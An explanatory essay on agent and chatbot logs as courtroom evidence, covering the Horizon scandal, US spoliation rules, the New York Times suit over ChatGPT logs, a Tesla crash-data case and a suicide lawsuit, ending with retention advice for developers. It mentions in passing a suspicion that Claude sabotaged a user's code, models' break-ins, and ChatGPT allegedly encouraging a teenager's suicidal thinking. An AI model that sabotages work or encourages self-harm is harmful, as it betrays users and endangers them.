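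The wording of a prompt can matter to a jury. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, an engineer whom 3M had hired as an expert produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The other side called him at trial and questioned his method, and the jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault in a verdict of $61.5 million. The prompts probably damaged his credibility, but it is unclear from the verdict how much they affected the 30%. Kozloski's request that a model check whether Claude had sabotaged his code would be open to the same attack.

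Regulators' hearings are less strict about evidence than courts are. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't bind US agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency holding a formal hearing accept almost any relevant material. A company may therefore have little chance of keeping a monitor's verdict out, and would do better to argue that it deserves little weight. The company can cross-examine witnesses, but only as far as needed for a full and true disclosure of the facts.

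State courts have their own rules. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a driver challenged a red-light camera ticket. California's supreme court held that the camera's images and data weren't hearsay, because a machine had generated them. California also presumes that a printout accurately represents the data in a computer, but not that the data is correct. If the attorney general's suit against OpenAI were tried under these rules, OpenAI could accept that a printed log matched the data in the computer and still argue that the data was wrong.

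### The Post Office Horizon case

English law went further than California's by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office Horizon case is the best-known example of the harm this presumption can do.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft or false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

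Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded in 1997 that the requirement served little purpose, partly because witnesses who knew almost nothing about a system could vouch for it. Parliament repealed the section, and courts returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments work correctly. If a defendant pointed to evidence of a fault, the prosecution had to prove that the system was reliable.

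Subpostmasters could see the shortfalls on their screens but not the cause. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of its faults and didn't get what they needed. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The Post Office and Fujitsu had the evidence that could have rebutted the presumption. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. These facts came out fully only after 555 claimants sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could cause false shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to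 stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. It had also dismissed Second Sight, an independent firm investigating the system.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more through legislation in 2024. The appeal judges blamed the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon and disclose what it knew, so the presumption was not the only cause of the wrongful convictions. If prosecutors had handed over the error log, defendants could have used it to rebut the presumption. But the presumption made it easier for the Post Office to withhold the log, because nobody had to examine Horizon until a defendant had found a fault in it.

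A developer accused on the basis of a customer's log could face a similar problem. The court would presume that the customer's harness had worked correctly, and the developer might be unable to point to a fault without records that only the customer held. SWE-agent's missing commands were as hard to spot as a false shortfall on Horizon. The presumption could also help a developer that offered its own log as a defence, because an injured customer would then have to find the fault.

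At the Ministry of Justice's invitation, Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented subpostmasters, and colleagues from law and computer science wrote *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The paper proposes that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults, change history and security audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record. For an agent's log, this would mean handing over the harness's bug reports and version history with the log itself. This would take far less work than proving every system reliable, but it would not expose faults that nobody had noticed.

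Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. It is unclear how far reform had progressed by late 2026, so anyone planning to rely on or challenge the presumption in England and Wales would need to check the current law.

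## Obtaining logs that the developer holds

The subpostmasters needed an error log that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had. The supplier in the wholesaler's case could face the same difficulty, because the model's full reasoning may exist only on the developer's servers. If the supplier sues in a US federal court, it can use discovery to demand that reasoning, inspect the developer's systems and question the developer's staff under oath.

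Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on electronic evidence, cautions that agent logs aren't open to discovery merely because they exist. The request must be relevant and proportionate, and the developer must control the logs. A judge can also issue a protective order and restrict where the inspection takes place. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, its experts had to search OpenAI's training data on OpenAI's laptops, in one room in San Francisco. The publishers in that case say that OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

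### When the duty to keep logs begins

Companies may normally delete data on a schedule. Under the test a federal appeals court stated in *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), a company must preserve data once it knows, or should know, that the data may be relevant to a lawsuit, even one that nobody has filed yet. The company must then suspend routine deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold.

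The duty to keep logs usually starts with a letter or a complaint, but an AI incident can start it earlier. Robinson points out that the first two organisations Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins hadn't noticed anything. Since an organisation can't ask for logs to be kept if it doesn't know about an attack, a developer that knows about one and can easily foresee a claim would be unwise to wait for a letter.

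### What a court can do about lost logs

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if:

- the party should have kept the records for a current or expected lawsuit
- it lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them
- further discovery can't restore or replace them

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. For example, the judge could stop the party that lost the data from using what remains of it, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss.

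Harsher penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. Before December 2015, several appeals courts had allowed such a presumption for mere negligence (Joseph, 2015, *Rule 37(e)*), but the rule ended that for electronic records. A company that destroys records on purpose probably expects them to be damaging, while a careless one is as likely to lose helpful records as harmful ones.

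Joseph adds that a judge who finds intent doesn't also have to find that the loss caused harm. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that intent only has to be more likely than not.

The table applies the rule to the wholesaler's case, assuming a developer that automatically deletes logs after 30 days.

| What happened to the log | Likely result |
|---|---|
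| The developer deletes it on schedule, before its staff could have known about the login | No penalty, because the duty had not begun |
| The supplier complains on day 10, but nobody switches off the automatic deletion | Measures to cure any harm, but no presumption |
| The same happens, but the wholesaler has a complete copy | No penalty under this rule, because the supplier can get the log elsewhere |
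| An engineer reads the complaint and deletes the log to keep it from the supplier | The court may presume that the log was unfavourable or give judgment for the supplier |

Intent is hard to prove when deletion is automatic, because the data is lost whether the company forgot to stop the deletion or chose to let it run. Courts have to infer intent from what the company knew at the time and how it explained the loss. If the company disobeyed an order to keep or hand over the data, the judge can also impose sanctions under Rule 37(b), which doesn't require intent.

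### The New York Times and the manipulated prompts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. It also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced those articles for users, a behavior engineers call regurgitation. Exhibit J to the complaint contained 100 examples of GPT-4 output that closely matched Times articles.

OpenAI responded in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug". It wrote that the Times appeared to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles, and had picked its examples from many attempts. It later told the court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce them.

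If OpenAI was right, the examples showed what someone could force the model to produce, but not what ordinary users received. To test this, each side needed records the other held. The Times knew how many of its attempts had failed, and OpenAI had the users' conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

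### The preservation order and the 20 million conversations

In January 2024, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve its models' output. A year later, the Times and other publishers that had sued asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested its deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI called this an unprecedented violation of privacy. The duty to keep new conversations ended by agreement in late September 2025.

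The publishers had asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the technical burden and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample but refused to hand it all over, offering to search it and supply only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

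OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

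The privacy objection was partly valid, because people describe their lives in ways that a filter for names won't catch. But heavy redaction can make logs worthless as evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 950 per conversation, in the sample it delivered in December 2025. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended.

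### What a random sample can show

The irrelevant conversations were a reason to produce the whole sample, because they are needed to calculate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles for its users. Exhibit J could show only that GPT-4 was able to reproduce them. A random sample of real conversations can be used to estimate the rate, since neither side wrote the prompts or picked the results. If OpenAI had supplied only the matches from its own search, it would have chosen the evidence, and the publishers could not have checked what the search had missed.

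OpenAI's defence also helped make the logs relevant. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* cites Reuters as reporting that Wang considered the logs useful for assessing the company's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

By September 2026 OpenAI was relying on the sample of 20 million conversations it had resisted producing. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim regurgitations of the publishers' works in the sample, a rate of 0.00012%. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words.

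OpenAI's expert also tried to force regurgitation, using more than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 works, and obtained an average of 2.3% of their content. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ChatGPT's ordinary users don't have. OpenAI says those experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. If these figures are accurate, they support OpenAI's claim that ordinary users rarely receive copied articles.

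The estimate is fairly imprecise because it depends on only 24 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.8 to 1.8 per million. At the same rate, the 120 million conversations that the publishers wanted would have contained about 144 cases, which would have cut the margin of error from about 40% to 16%. Even a rate as low as 1.2 per million would produce about 12,000 regurgitations in every 10 billion conversations.

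An average over two years could also hide a higher rate early on. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the company added a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers also dispute that the sample is random. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, though those two figures add up to about 9%. Even if the missing conversations had contained regurgitation at ten times the average rate, the sample would have had about 43 cases instead of 24, or about two per million. The replacements alone are therefore unlikely to change the conclusion that verbatim copying is rare. They could matter more for a separate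 claim about articles that ChatGPT fetched from the web while answering, because the publishers say the sample underrepresents those conversations.

A more serious gap is that the sample excludes conversations users deleted before it was drawn. People who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall may have been more likely than most to delete those conversations. The remaining redactions could also hide copying, since a search for a long passage may fail if a name within it has been removed.

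### The request for sanctions

In their motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting them after Wang's order. They ask the court to infer intent largely from OpenAI's statements about what it could not do. In May 2025, OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. Wang later found that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" Monaco's first deposition (questioning under oath) and ordered a second.

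According to the publishers, Monaco then revealed that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and that it had tools to search them. Redactions hide much of his testimony, so outsiders can't tell how directly it contradicts his declaration. The publishers also say that OpenAI searched some of its logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the Times sued.

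*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. OpenAI calls the publishers' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It had argued earlier that the 78 million conversations were unrepresentative, and in May 2026 it said the publishers had been able to inspect them since April 2025.

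The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. This fits the alleged harm fairly well, because it would stop OpenAI from benefiting from gaps it caused. They also want the court to treat it as established that the logs show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. This second request goes much further. If OpenAI has reported the experts' results correctly, the surviving logs contain very little verbatim copying. The court would therefore have to presume that the deleted logs were very different, which Rule 37(e) allows only if it finds intent, or impose the finding as a penalty for disobeying its orders.

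Deleting logs may also have weakened OpenAI's own case. The publishers allege that it destroyed virtually all the logs from its API, the interface that programmers use to run its models. If the Times ran its tests through the API, OpenAI could have used those logs to prove how many attempts the Times needed.

On 2 November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). There were no reports of a decision on sanctions either.

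### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and looked away from the road.

Electrek (2025) reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for this "collision snapshot", Tesla told them it didn't exist.

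Deleting a file often removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs had a forensic copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer and took it to a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the key data within minutes, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025). He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

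Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, testified that Tesla had the data within minutes of the crash. The car deleted its copy only after Tesla acknowledged receiving the data. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it on purpose.

The evidence was also relevant to whether Autopilot was defective. The car had detected that it was leaving the drivable area but neither warned the driver nor braked, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, and pointed to its warnings that drivers must always be ready to take over.

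On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much the missing data contributed to that sum. The plaintiffs did not need a presumption about what the snapshot contained, because they could show the jury the data itself and Tesla's earlier denial that it existed.

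In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. An appeal would go to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, but it is unclear how far one had progressed by late 2026.

People accusing an AI developer will seldom be able to recover evidence this way. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, explains in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla also keeps data on a memory card behind the dashboard. A model running in the developer's data centre leaves its users no comparable record, so they have only what the harness saved, which may be incomplete.

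### When both sides quote the same chats

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Their complaint quotes conversations in which they allege ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but OpenAI never intervened.

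In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and said the full history shows that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's selection against them.

This dispute is about what happened to one person, not how often ChatGPT behaves this way, so it calls for the complete log of his conversations, in order and with the time of each message. A random sample of other people's conversations wouldn't settle it. Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, since ChatGPT may have recommended help many times over several months and also written the passages that the parents quote. In that case, the timing of the messages would matter more than the number of times ChatGPT recommended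 help, especially in his final hours. The log can show what ChatGPT wrote, but the court would still have to decide whether those messages contributed to his death.

### What a developer should keep, and from when

A developer doesn't have to keep every log for ever. Privacy laws may require it to delete some, and Rule 37(e) demands only reasonable steps. But once its staff learn that a model may have harmed someone outside the company, it should stop automatic deletion for the runs involved and keep:

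- the complete transcripts, including reasoning that customers can't see
- the network records, the instructions, and the exact versions of the model and harness
- the monitors' scores and flags
- a random sample of ordinary runs from the same period, drawn before anyone knows what they contain
- the results of its own searches and tests, including unfavourable ones
- a record of what it had already deleted, when and why

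The developer has to act quickly to preserve its logs. According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable form for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them. A developer with a similar system could lose the searchable version while its lawyers were still discussing a complaint. Robinson advises organisations to set retention periods and decide who is responsible for agent logs before anyone asks for them. This advice also applies to customers, who may hold the only other copy.

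Developers should take the same care with public denials. A developer that calls a customer's examples unrepresentative is making a claim about all its other logs, so a judge may well let the customer examine some of them. If the developer has deleted those logs, it can't prove its claim. If it quotes only the passages that help it, the customer will ask for the rest. A denial is more credible if the developer states which logs its staff searched, how they searched them and which were already missing.
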